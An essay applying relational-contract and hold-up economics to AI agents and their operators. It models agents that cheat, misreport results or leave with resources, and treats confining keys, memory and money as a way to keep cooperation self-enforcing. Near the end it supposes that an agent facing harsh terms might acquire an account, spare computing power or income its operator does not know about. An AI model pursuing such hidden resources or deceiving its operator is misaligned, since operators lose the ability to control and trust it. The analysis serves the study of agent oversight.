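# Making it costly for an AI agent to leave: relationship-specific assets and non-portable resources

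## How an agreement can hold without outside enforcement

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off, so no court has to step in. Much ordinary business relies on such agreements. A purchasing agent told the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay in a 1963 study, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business". Malcomson (2010) quotes the remark at the start of *Relational Incentive Contracts*, a survey of the theory. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when the value of the future relationship sustains it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe these contracts as widespread, from unwritten understandings about promotion inside a company to long supply relationships between companies.

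The theory was developed for firms, suppliers and employees, but it fits AI systems that act on their own account rather well in one respect, because courts cannot enforce agreements against them. A firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents have no equivalent yet. A court could enforce an agreement against an agent only if the agent had legal standing and owned assets that the court could seize. Lawmakers might create that status, or might make a registered person liable for everything an agent does, though Hadfield and Koh note that liability law seldom covers conduct the person could not foresee or control. For now, someone with a grievance against their own agent can do little except end the relationship.

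An agent may keep its side of an agreement because it is rewarded more for staying or has less to gain by leaving. Limiting what the agent can take with it or use elsewhere reduces what it gains by leaving. Employers have long tried this with employees through noncompete agreements and trade-secret law.

### AI agents and what they run on

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps toward goals, with access to tools, accounts or money. The other party to the relationship is its operator, the person or firm that runs it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It included a system only if it could do most of a task independently, break a high-level objective into smaller ones, change things in the world through tools, and handle loosely worded instructions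 across related tasks. The test of planning was modest, requiring only three or more tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

An AI agent needs a model, somewhere to run, login accounts, memory that lasts between sessions, and money if it is to buy anything. In 2026, other parties typically supply all of these. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and only the frontier companies and Chinese developers run their own models.

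Anthropic's hosted service for agents is a fair example of how an agent gets its other resources. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the customer picks the model, the instructions and the tools, then decides whether the agent runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's own machines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a vault for account keys. The sandbox holds only a placeholder for each key, and the real key is added at the network boundary when a request goes out to a domain the customer has approved. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memory is stored as files that developers can export, roll back and redact. Anthropic calls these memories portable, but it is the developer who can take them elsewhere. From here on, portable means usable by its holder after the relationship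 ends, and an agent on this service has no portable memory.

Money is the newest of the resources. In May 2026, AWS's *Agents that transact* announced a preview of a service through which agents pay for data, web content and other agents' work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, end users fund the agent's wallet and must give the agent permission to spend for them. Each payment session has a maximum spend and an expiry time, and the agent never sees the raw credentials. The agent is therefore spending someone else's money, possibly that of the operator's customer.

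If these arrangements worked as designed, an agent that left its operator would take nothing with it and have no computer to run on. Vendors build their products this way in 2026, but a more capable agent might find resources by other routes, and an operator might choose to let its agent earn and keep something.

### Staying, leaving and cheating

An agent exits when it ends the relationship and carries on elsewhere, and it defects when it breaks the agreement, whether or not it leaves. An agent that completes its work, hands back its keys and starts working for someone else has exited without defecting, while one that stays and misreports its results has only defected. Operators have most to fear from an agent that does both, taking what it can and leaving.

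A party's outside option, written w, is what it would get per period if the relationship ended. Its discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the party puts on the next period compared with this one, taking into account the chance that there is a next period. At δ = 0.8, a payment of 10 next period is worth 8 now. The 0.8 may reflect impatience, a one-in-five chance each period that everything stops, or a mix of the two. Baker and colleagues interpret δ in their "infinitely" repeated model as reflecting the chance of stopping, so the parties need not live forever as long as they end together at a random date.

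The economist Lester Telser gave the idea its standard form in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), in which a party quits exactly when the gain from stopping now exceeds the discounted gain it expects from continuing. In a 1987 book chapter with the same title, Telser explained that the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. No third party decides whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. Similarly, an operator whose agent has overspent must decide for itself whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

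Telser's rule contains two conditions. The first, the participation constraint, is that the agent must do better by staying than by leaving honestly, or it will leave. Staying must also be better than cheating, which brings a one-time gain before the relationship ends; this is the incentive constraint. Malcomson also states the two conditions separately, as individual rationality and incentive compatibility. An agreement can meet one and fail the other, as a small example will show.

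### The threshold

Suppose the agent earns c in every period in which it cooperates. If it defects and leaves, it earns d once and then its outside option w in each later period. Assume d > c, so the agent has something to gain by cheating, and c > w, so it would rather stay than leave without cheating. The condition c > w is the participation constraint.

Cooperating forever is worth c now, δc next period, δ²c the period after, and so on. The series adds up to c/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth d now, followed by w in every later period, which comes to d + δw/(1 − δ). The agent keeps the agreement if

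c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δw/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, which is positive, gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(d − w) ≥ d − c. Dividing by d − w, also positive, leaves the condition in its useful form:

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − w).

The numerator of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is the drop from the agent's payoff in the period when it cheats to its payoff per period outside the relationship. When the gain is large and the drop is small, only a patient agent will cooperate.

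If, for illustration, the agent earns c = 10 a period by cooperating, w = 6 a period outside the relationship and d = 30 in the period it defects, and its discount factor is δ = 0.8, then the participation constraint holds. Staying is worth 10/0.2 = 50, while leaving honestly today is worth 6/0.2 = 30. But cooperation requires a discount factor of at least (30 − 10)/(30 − 6) = 20/24, or about 0.83, which is slightly more than the agent's. Defecting is worth 30 now plus 24 from later periods, a total of 54, so the agent would cheat even though it is better off in the relationship than out of it.

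If the outside option falls to 2 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to 20/28, or about 0.71. Defecting is then worth 30 + 8 = 38, less than the 50 from keeping the agreement, so the agreement holds.

| Outside option w | Value of staying | Value of defecting and leaving | Threshold for δ | At δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 54 | 0.83 | Fails |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0.80 | Just holds |
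| 2 | 50 | 38 | 0.71 | Holds |
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 0.67 | Holds |

The last row is relevant to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which derives a discount-factor threshold for a long-lived personal AI agent that earns a bonus for good work and permanently loses it after a verified failure. The paper sets the payoff after failure to zero, so its threshold is the formula above with w = 0. That may be reasonable for an agent that owns nothing, but it makes the threshold too low for an agent with somewhere else to go. In the running example, an operator who assumed w = 0 would expect cooperation at a discount factor of 0.7, when the true threshold is 0.83.

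### Raising the pay or lowering the alternatives

Under the formula, an operator can make staying more attractive relative to defecting by raising c, the reward for staying, or by lowering d, the reward for cheating, or w, the reward for being elsewhere. At δ = 0.8, raising c by 1 per period adds 5 to the value of staying, because the agent collects it in this period and every later one. Lowering w by 1 reduces the value of defecting by 4, while lowering d by 1 reduces it by only 1, because the agent collects d once. To close the gap of 4 in the example, the operator could raise c from 10 to 10.8, lower w from 6 to 5, or lower d from 30 to 26.

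Raising c and lowering w also differ in cost. If the operator pays for the increase in c itself, it pays in every period while the relationship lasts. The main appeal of lowering w is that it costs the operator nothing per period in this simple model, because an agent that cooperates never collects w. The model leaves out the price of building the restrictions and what an operator might do with an agent that has nowhere else to go.

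Some of the product features above already affect these quantities, whether or not their designers intended it. The spending cap on a payment session limits d, the amount an agent could take at one time. A key that never enters the sandbox lowers w, because the agent cannot use the key after leaving. Any technical, contractual or legal arrangement that makes a resource non-portable is a form of confinement.

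In Baker and colleagues' model of firms, even a mediocre spot market (one-off trades with no continuing relationship) can make a better relational contract impossible, because the party tempted to break its word can fall back on that market. As w, the value of the outside alternative, rises toward c, the threshold for patience rises toward 1, and once w equals c, no degree of patience is enough.

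Using a single w obscures a distinction Malcomson makes between what a party gets after a breach and what it gets when the relationship ends through nobody's fault. The two can differ, for instance because others are wary of a partner whose last relationship ended badly. Suppose an agent that leaves honestly earns 6 outside, and one that has cheated earns 2. The threshold then depends on the 2, so the agreement holds at δ = 0.8, and the honest agent still earns 6 if it leaves. Confinement that cuts every departing agent's outside earnings to 2 gives the same threshold but leaves honest agents worse off.

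The remaining practical question is whether tying an agent's computing power, credentials and earnings to one relationship can keep cooperation self-enforcing as the agent's opportunities elsewhere grow. The operator also has temptations to break the agreement, so a full answer has to account for what both sides stand to lose.

### What the model takes for granted

The first assumption is that the operator detects every breach. Leaving reveals a breach, but an agent that cheats and stays may go unnoticed. Malcomson allows for this by having the purchaser check quality only with some probability. If the example with w = 2 is changed in the same way, and an agent that isn't caught carries on as before, the agreement holds only if the operator catches at least five breaches in eight (a probability of 0.625). If the operator catches only half, the agent does better to cheat, although the threshold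 of 0.71 implied that it would comply. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) contains a theorem that, once two agents are patient enough, keeping a contract they have agreed is an equilibrium of their repeated game, meaning that neither gains by departing from it alone. The theorem assumes public monitoring that reveals every violation after each round, and it shows that compliance can be sustained, not that the agents will comply.

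The players must also not know when the repetition will end. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, treats this as crucial. If they do know, the agent has nothing to lose in the last period and takes d. The operator can foresee this, so it has no reason to keep its own promises in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An operator that tells its agent when the agent will be retired risks the same problem.

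The largest assumption is that the agent weighs future payoffs at all. The formula takes for granted that the agent has a discount factor, δ, but it is not obvious that today's systems do. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models behave much like the textbook economic agent, alongside work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives each agent a private discount factor but describes language models as samplers of plausible actions rather than maximisers of expected utility. He proves that such agents can still approach an equilibrium of a repeated game if they learn enough from past play. An operator can't conclude from this that the agents will cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is often an equilibrium too.

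Kang also shows that an agent that predicts only its counterpart's next move, and responds one period at a time, should not be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards. His simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, confirmed this across five repeated games. Lowering w has no effect on such an agent, because w arrives only in later periods. The operator would have to lower d to c instead.

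## Relationship-specific assets and the hold-up problem

An agent's outside option depends on which of its resources still work for it after it leaves. Some are as useful to the next operator as to the present one, while others lose most of their value when the agent leaves, even if it keeps them. An asset is relationship-specific if it is worth more inside one relationship than in its best use outside it. A party that has built up such assets has a reason to stay even if no rule or lock holds it there, but the other party can exploit its dependence.

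### General and specific assets

The economist Gary Becker drew the distinction for skills in his 1964 book *Human Capital*. General skills raise a worker's output at many employers, while specific skills raise it mainly at the employer where the worker learned them. Reading a balance sheet is a general skill, while knowing which of a company's three customer databases to trust is a specific one. Becker argued that an employer in a competitive labour market has no reason to pay for general training, because other employers would pay the trained worker its full value. Workers therefore pay for it themselves, often through lower wages while they learn. Specific training is worth little to other employers, so the worker and the employer providing it tend to share the cost and the return.

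Oliver Williamson extended the idea from skills to assets of all kinds. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call an asset specific if it would lose productive value when redeployed to other uses or users. Site specificity arises when a supplier builds next door to its customer. Physical specificity comes from equipment shaped to one customer's product, and human specificity from knowledge of one partner's people and methods. Assets are dedicated when a supplier adds capacity for one large customer and would struggle to sell the output if that customer left. Brand names and tight timing can create specificity too. A party may create specificity deliberately, as a hostage it would lose by leaving, but specificity also builds up unplanned as people who work together learn each other's ways.

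Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start, but once the winner has made investments that suit only this buyer, the two depend on each other, and competition from the losing bidders no longer constrains how either one bargains. Tadelis and Williamson call this the "Fundamental Transformation".

### Quasi-rent

The quasi-rent is the difference between an asset's value inside the relationship and its value in the best alternative use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press whose owner prints for publisher B at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the daily share of its purchase price. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth $1,000 a day.

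Printing for B leaves the owner $4,000 a day after running costs. The best alternative, printing for C, would leave $2,000, so the quasi-rent is $2,000. B could cut what it pays almost to $3,500 and the owner would still do better to keep printing for B. If C did not exist, the best alternative would be the $1,000 from moving the press, and the quasi-rent would be $3,000. Klein and colleagues use "quasi-rent" for the $3,000 in both cases and call the $2,000 its appropriable part. Here quasi-rent always means the part that depends on the particular partner, since that is what the partner can threaten.

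A sunk cost is one the owner cannot recover, and it need not be specific to a particular trading partner. The press costs $4,000 a day and moving it would recover only $1,000, so $3,000 is sunk. If C also offered $5,500, the $3,000 would still be sunk, but the quasi-rent would be zero and the owner could ignore any threat from B.

An asset can be valuable without being specific. Klein and colleagues point out that if an owner can transfer an asset to another user without cost or loss, the asset has no quasi-rent, even if barriers to competition let it earn a monopoly rent.

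Suppose the law forbade the owner to print for C. The owner's best alternative would fall to $1,000, just as if C had vanished, and B could push the price lower. But the press would be as useful to C as before, and lifting the ban would restore the owner's position at once. Confinement, such as a ban on moving an asset, likewise reduces what the holder can earn elsewhere, whereas specificity reduces what the asset could earn elsewhere in anyone's hands.

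### Sorting what an agent holds

Suppose an agent has spent a year working for one operator. It has a memory of the firm's systems, some tools it wrote for the firm's software, the general skill that came with its model, and perhaps some money. The table sorts these by how useful each would be to a different operator if the agent could take it along.

| Holding | Use to another operator | Specific to this operator? | Effect of confinement on w |
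|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one firm's systems | Little | Mostly | Small |
| Tools built for one operator | Some, after rewriting | Partly | Moderate |
| General skill, such as coding | Full | No | Large |
| Money | Full | No | Large |

Confining a resource has the most effect when the resource would be useful outside the relationship. An operator gains little by locking down an agent's memory of the operator's filing system, because the agent could hardly have used it anywhere else. But locking down the agent's money lowers w by everything the money would have earned or bought elsewhere.

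Two rows of the table need qualifying. A memory that is useless for another firm's daily work may still be valuable to a competitor or an attacker if it includes customer lists or security weaknesses. That raises both w and d, the one-time gain from defecting. General skill may fetch less outside than the table suggests, because most commercial agents run on a few widely available models, and another operator can often rent the same skill without hiring this particular agent.

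### The hold-up argument

To hold someone up, in the economic sense, is to use the other party's dependence to extract better terms after that party has committed itself. Klein and colleagues trace the term to Victor Goldberg, who used it in a 1976 article on regulation. The argument has four steps:

1. One party makes an investment that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it.
2. The contract leaves gaps, or enforcing it costs too much.
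3. Once the investment is in place, the other party demands better terms, and the investor accepts anything that beats its best alternative.
4. The investor foresees this and invests less than would be best for the two of them together.

Contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee every contingency and writing them all down would cost too much. Tadelis and Williamson add that courts often lack the speed and knowledge to fill the gaps well. Even a clear contract may not help much. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which in the 1970s cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had still not decided the lawsuits, and customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised.

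Either side could use a pretext to renegotiate. Publisher B could plead that the newspaper business is depressed and that it can't go on unless the press owner cuts the price. The owner has leverage too, because B can't wait for another press when its newspaper must come out tomorrow. The owner could report breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs to push the price above $5,500, and B would have trouble proving the claims false. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Books are less urgent, and a press anywhere in the United States can print them.

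An example with an agent shows the loss in the fourth step. Suppose the agent can spend 10 now, from its own budget or in forgone earnings, to learn the operator's systems, and that this produces an extra 4 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.8, those gains are worth 16 today, so the investment would leave the two parties 6 better off in total. But the learning is useless elsewhere, and the operator can reopen the terms once the agent has paid for it. If they split the gains equally, a common assumption in the theory, the agent receives 8 for its 10 and is better off not learning.

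Any step in this argument can fail. An agent that doesn't foresee the renegotiation will invest anyway, and the operator will profit at its expense, but their combined gains won't shrink, at least the first time. An operator that values its reputation with other agents or suppliers may keep its word. The operator may also pay the 10 itself, in which case the agent's fear of renegotiation doesn't prevent the investment. Operators on today's hosted services already pay for the computing time in which an agent builds up its memory, so for now the investment at risk is mostly theirs, and the company that supplies the model is able to exploit it.

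### The property-rights version

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, developed the property-rights theory, a formal theory of who should own the assets. *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (Hart, 2009) explains how it differs from Williamson's transaction-cost economics. In Williamson's approach, the parties waste resources fighting over the quasi-rent after the investment has been made. In the property-rights theory, they avoid that waste by bargaining, and the damage comes earlier, because each party invests with the coming division in mind. Ownership should therefore depend on how much an extra unit of investment adds to the quasi-rent, rather than on how large the quasi-rent is.

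Ownership matters in this theory because the owner decides what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover, and can withhold it if negotiations fail. This gives the owner a stronger fallback position, so it keeps more of the return on its own investment and has more reason to invest. The other party has a weaker fallback position and invests less. The asset should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more, although the other party's lower investment usually causes some loss.

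The theory gives a reason to let the agent own its memory. Suppose the knowledge that adds 4 a period inside the relationship would add 2 elsewhere if the agent could take it along. The agent's fallback rises by 2, and it splits the remaining 2 equally with the operator, so it collects 3 a period. Those payments are worth 12 today, more than the 10 it spends, so it invests. The operator gains 1 a period that it would not have had without the investment.

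The drawback is that w has risen by 2, which an operator relying on confinement wants to avoid. With δ = 0.8 and d = 30, the threshold condition gives 6 + 0.8w as the lowest pay at which the agent keeps the agreement. The rise in w therefore raises that minimum by 1.6, but the agent's pay has risen by 3. On these figures, the agent that owns its memory invests more and has less reason to defect. This would not hold if a competitor would buy the memory, because ownership would then raise d as well.

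### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades economists have illustrated hold-up with General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies for GM. According to Klein and colleagues (1978), the two companies signed a ten-year contract in 1919 under which GM would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. Closed metal bodies required specialised stamping machines, and the exclusive commitment protected Fisher from the risk that GM would demand lower prices once Fisher had bought the machines. But the commitment also took away GM's main threat, to buy elsewhere, so the contract set the price at Fisher's cost plus 17.6 percent. It also barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and it sent price disputes to arbitration.

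Demand then shifted sharply to closed cars, which made up more than 65 percent of GM's production by 1924. Fisher was producing far more bodies for each dollar of capital, and GM thought the price was too high. According to the 1978 account, Fisher also refused to build its plants beside GM's assembly plants. By 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it completed its purchase of Fisher. Klein later added that Fisher had profited from the cost-plus formula by using inefficient, labour-intensive methods.

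This history has not held up well. In *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*, Langlois (2018) counts at least five papers against the theory and the history. One critic was Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article had asked why firms exist. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) showed that GM already owned 60 percent of Fisher before it bought the remaining 40 percent in 1926. He also found that Fisher had not located its plants far from GM's, and he concluded that no hold-up occurred.

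Coase's doubts went back to 1932, when he visited American factories on a travelling scholarship. In a letter that March he set out the specific-asset argument almost in its modern form, but it did not impress the businessmen he raised it with. They told him that a customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith in Milwaukee, which made car frames mainly for GM. Its equipment was largely specific to GM and its plant was hundreds of miles from the assembly lines, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

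*The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) likewise concluded that the companies' relationship before the merger showed trust rather than opportunism. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) gives the most useful account for thinking about agents. Freeland argues that GM wanted the six Fisher brothers' specialised knowledge and bought the rest of the company mainly because it feared the brothers would leave, and because new plants were difficult to finance. The hold-up came afterwards, when the brothers were GM employees and used their knowledge to extract better terms.

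GM could buy Fisher's factories but not the brothers' knowledge. Hart had argued that owning the factories would be enough, because the brothers would have had no comparable plant to work in if they left. An operator makes a similar assumption when it relies on control of the computers to control the agent. Freeland's evidence suggests that this assumption can be wrong when the other party's knowledge is hard to replace. An operator has one advantage over GM because it may be able to read and copy the agent's memory files, although they may not contain everything the agent knows how to do.

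Klein revises his account in a later reply, the chapter *Asset specificity and holdups*. He accepts that all of Fisher's new plants of 1922–24 stood beside GM's, but distinguishes Fisher's threat from the way it carried out the hold-up. The contract did not cover GM's 1922 request for the plants, and Fisher agreed only after GM put up half of the extra capital. GM kept paying the same cost-plus price, which it had designed to give Fisher a return on Fisher's own capital, so money flowed to Fisher even though no plant was built in the wrong place. Klein does find some waste in 1925–26, when the companies could not agree on a new plant in Flint and Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit.

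The dating of the breakdown has changed along with the mechanism. In the 1978 article, relations had become intolerable by 1924. In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein says the contract worked well for more than five years before it broke down, and the later chapter dates the hold-up to 1922. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Coase compares opportunism to fraud, whereas Klein thinks a hold-up requires no deceit, only a gap in the contract and a party whose reputation is not valuable enough to stop it from exploiting that gap. Even in Klein's version, the plants were built where GM wanted them, so the case is poor evidence that hold-up leads to underinvestment.

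### Evidence from coal contracts

Better evidence comes from comparing many contracts. Paul Joskow's 1987 study of contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities found that the parties signed longer contracts when specific investments mattered more. Such investments clearly matter for a power station at the mouth of a mine, which would be costly to supply from anywhere else and may be the mine's only nearby customer. Klein describes broader support for the related prediction that companies are more likely to merge when their investments are more specific, all else equal.

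The coal contracts show that companies take precautions against hold-up, but not how often hold-up happens or how much investment the threat of it prevents. Both would be hard to observe if the precautions work. The companies can also sign long contracts and take each other to court. An AI agent cannot yet do either, so it lacks the usual protection.

### The self-enforcing range

An agreement can last even when contracts and reputations are imperfect. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, argues that parties combine court enforcement with private enforcement, meaning the losses each would suffer if the other ended the relationship or if its own reputation fell. Together, these determine a self-enforcing range of market conditions in which both parties keep their word. A hold-up occurs when market conditions move outside that range.

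In the running example, the agreement holds as long as the agent's outside option, w, is no higher than 5. Above that the agent defects, although its work and pay have not changed and it has no new complaint against the operator. With w at 2, the agreement holds until d, the gain from defecting, reaches 42.

In Hart's model, a better outside option breaks a working agreement even though neither side leaves. Each side can withhold small acts of cooperation that no contract can specify. If one side forces a renegotiation, the other resents it, both withhold that cooperation, and part of the value of the trade disappears.

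For example, suppose a buyer values a job at 100 and the seller's cost is 40, so trade on good terms creates 60. After a forced renegotiation, trade creates only 40. Each side could get 10 elsewhere, so in a renegotiation each would receive that 10 plus half of the remaining 20, or 20 in total. The seller therefore honours any price of at least 60, and the buyer honours any price up to 80. Suppose they agree on 65.

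Now the seller's outside option rises to 24. Renegotiating would give the seller that 24 plus half of the remaining 6, or 27, while the agreed price gives it only 25, so the seller forces a renegotiation. The total value falls from 60 to 40, and the buyer gets 13 instead of 35. The range of prices that both sides would honour has moved to between 67 and 87, and the old price is just below it. If they had agreed on 70 at the start, neither side would have forced a renegotiation.

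Hart's proposed remedies include indexing the price to a verifiable measure of industry conditions. He suggests this may help explain the indexed prices that Joskow and others found in long-term contracts. An operator could do something similar by linking an agent's pay to the going rate for comparable work, so that c rises when w does. This would cost more than confinement, but the agreement could stay within its range even as the agent's outside opportunities grew.

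The resentment in the model comes from research on people, and we can't assume that an AI agent would withhold help because it felt badly treated. Without resentment, the range shrinks to a single price, and any change in either side's outside option is a reason to renegotiate. But renegotiation would also cause no loss, so the instability would matter less.

### When the confined agent is the one at risk

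Confinement makes the agent more loyal and also strengthens the operator's bargaining position. In the running example, the lowest pay that prevents defection is 10.8 when w = 6, but 7.6 if confinement reduces w to 2. An operator that had promised the agent 10 could therefore cut its pay to 7.6 and still expect it to cooperate. Workers whose right to stay in a country depends on one employer face similar pressure.

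The cut would save the operator 2.4 a period but use up the margin of safety that confinement had created. The agreement holds until w reaches 5 if the agent earns 10, but only until w rises above 2 if it earns 7.6. If an operator confines its agent and then takes the whole benefit by lowering the agent's pay, the agreement is as fragile as it would be with an unconfined agent paid 10.8.

An agent that foresees the cut has little reason to believe the promise of 10. It also has no reason to spend anything of its own on learning the operator's systems, because an operator free to change the terms can take back the entire gain. In the earlier example the agent declined to invest even though it expected to keep half of the 16, and here it can expect to keep nothing.

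Harsh terms may cause the operator a worse problem than underinvestment, because they could lead a capable agent to seek out the alternatives that confinement was meant to remove. Klein and colleagues observe that a publisher worried about hold-up may pay for standby printing facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile. The equivalent for an agent would be a second source of income, spare computing power or an account that the operator doesn't know about, all of which raise w.

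The operator can limit the problem by giving up some of its discretion. It could pay in advance for whatever it wants the agent to learn, fix the terms for a period so that it cannot change them alone, or let the agent keep assets of modest outside value, as in the memory example. Giving up too much is also risky. If Klein is right about 1922, Fisher Body was able to extract better terms because GM had promised to buy from nobody else.

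An agent that follows its instructions and gives no weight to future payoffs will learn the operator's systems whether or not it expects to benefit, but lowering w does not influence that agent. Confinement can keep an agent loyal only if the agent considers future payoffs, and that same foresight makes it wary of being held up.

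## Value destroyed at separation and value seized by the other side

A confined agent has reason to fear its operator, and an operator has reason to fear an agent that could leave with something valuable. Either can reassure the other by offering a hostage, something valuable it would lose if the relationship ended. Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* developed this idea for companies that support their trade with specialised investments they could not recover. A hostage strengthens an agreement if nobody collects its value at separation, but may not if the other side does.

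### What makes a good hostage

A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it and worth little to the party that holds it. *U* (Parisi, 2017), a chapter of Parisi's dictionary of law and economics, retells Williamson's illustration, in which a besieged king who has to give one of his two daughters as a hostage gives the uglier one, because her captors are less likely to run off with her. Collateral, by contrast, is generally worth about the same to both parties. A holder that would profit from the forfeit has a reason to cause it. Parisi's example is the golden parachute, a large payment that a company promises an employee in case it dismisses them. If the payment is too attractive, the employee may provoke the dismissal to collect it.

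The holder also has to judge how much the giver would mind losing the hostage, often without a market price. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal hostage but overestimated the boy's value to his father, who broke his word anyway. An operator could make the same mistake by holding on to memory files that its agent doesn't need.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) uses a trust game to show how a hostage can support trust. One player decides whether to trust the other, who can then honour the trust or abuse it for a larger payoff. If they play only once, the second player would abuse the trust, so the first never offers it, and both do worse than if trust had been offered and honoured. The second player can change this by first posting a hostage that it loses only if it abuses the trust. Trust becomes an equilibrium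 when the hostage is worth more to that player than the gain from abuse.

In the running example, the agent gets 30 instead of 10 by defecting, a gain of 20. A hostage worth more than 20 would stop it from defecting even if it never dealt with the operator again. But staying also brings the agent 4 more per period than leaving, which is worth 16 today, so a hostage of 4 is enough.

Raub's main example is an employer that trains an employee who might then quit. The employee could agree by contract to repay part of the training costs after leaving early, or could buy a house near the job. Either would make quitting expensive, but the employer would receive the repayment and get nothing from the cost of moving house. The employer may still learn something from the purchase, because an employee who expected a better offer elsewhere would hesitate to buy. Repayment looks better for the employer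 because it makes up some of the loss, but this becomes a problem when the employer can cheat too.

### When both sides can cheat

The threshold in the running example concerned the agent alone. An operator can also renege, for instance by taking a period's work and withholding the pay. Subtracting the current period's c from both sides of the agent's original condition gives

d − c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (c − w).

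The left side is the agent's temptation, its one-time gain from reneging. The right side is the present value of what it would lose in later periods. If the operator earns v per period inside the relationship and u outside it, and gains g at once by reneging, its condition is

g ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (v − u).

Write S for the joint surplus, c + v. Adding the two conditions gives

(d − c) + g ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (S − w − u).

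If the two sides' combined temptations to cheat are greater than δ/(1 − δ) times the amount by which the joint surplus exceeds the sum of their outside options, at least one side will cheat whatever the agent is paid. Otherwise, there is some rate of pay at which neither will. Raising the agent's pay by 1 per period makes staying better by 5 for the agent and worse by 5 for the operator, so pay shifts the incentive to stay between them without changing the total.

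Baker and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their model of companies, using an interest rate r. Their 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ), so a discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent per period.

Suppose the joint surplus is 15 per period, of which the agent gets 10 and the operator 5. The operator could earn 3 per period without the agent and would gain 5 at once by reneging. The agent's temptation is 20 and the operator's is 5, for a total of 25. Subtracting the agent's outside option of 6 and the operator's of 3 from the joint surplus leaves 6 per period. Multiplying this by 4 gives 24, which is 1 less than the total temptation, so the agreement fails.

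An operator that considered only the agent's incentive to cheat would raise the agent's pay to 10.8, which was enough when only the agent could cheat. But the operator would then earn 4.2 per period. It would gain 5.8 by withholding the pay and lose only 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 afterwards. An agent that can work this out has no reason to expect the operator to pay the higher amount.

### Destroying a balance or seizing it

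Suppose the agent has a balance that is worth 8 to it during the relationship and vanishes at separation. The agent's temptation falls from 20 to 12, and the total falls to 17, well below 24. Pay doesn't need to change, because the agent would lose 16 in later periods to gain 12, and the operator would lose 8 to gain 5.

If the operator seizes the balance instead, the agent's temptation still falls to 12, but the operator's rises from 5 to 13, so the total is 25 again. The agent would now keep its word, but the operator could gain 13 by falsely accusing it of a breach and would lose only 8 in later periods. There is no outside judge to reject the accusation.

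Locking the balance so that neither side can use it alone doesn't destroy it, because after a separation the two can still gain 8 by unlocking it together. If they can do so at no cost and share the 8 equally, the agent loses only 4 and the operator gains 4.

| What happens to the balance of 8 at separation | Agent's temptation | Operator's temptation | Total | Limit of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
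| There is no balance | 20 | 5 | 25 | Fails |
| It vanishes | 12 | 5 | 17 | Holds |
| The operator seizes it | 12 | 13 | 25 | Fails |
| The two unlock it and share it | 16 | 9 | 25 | Fails |

The same reasoning applies to the outside options. If confinement cuts the agent's outside option w from 6 to 5, the limit rises from 24 to 28 and the agreement holds. But if the operator collects what the agent loses, perhaps by continuing to use accounts the agent built up, the operator's outside option u rises from 3 to 4 and the limit stays at 24. Confinement strengthens the agreement only if the agent loses more than the operator gains.

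A threat to destroy value also has to be believable. The study note *Williamson (1983)* (2016) dismisses Williamson's argument on this ground, because whoever holds a hostage will execute or return it depending on what suits them at the time. King Stephen, for example, spared his hostage William Marshal. The objection is weaker when the loss doesn't depend on anyone's decision. An employee who quits has to pay for the move whatever the employer wants, and software could delete an agent's balance at separation without either side's approval. But an operator that controls the software can change it, so the agent would have to trust the operator not to seize the balance instead.

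### Specificity by choice

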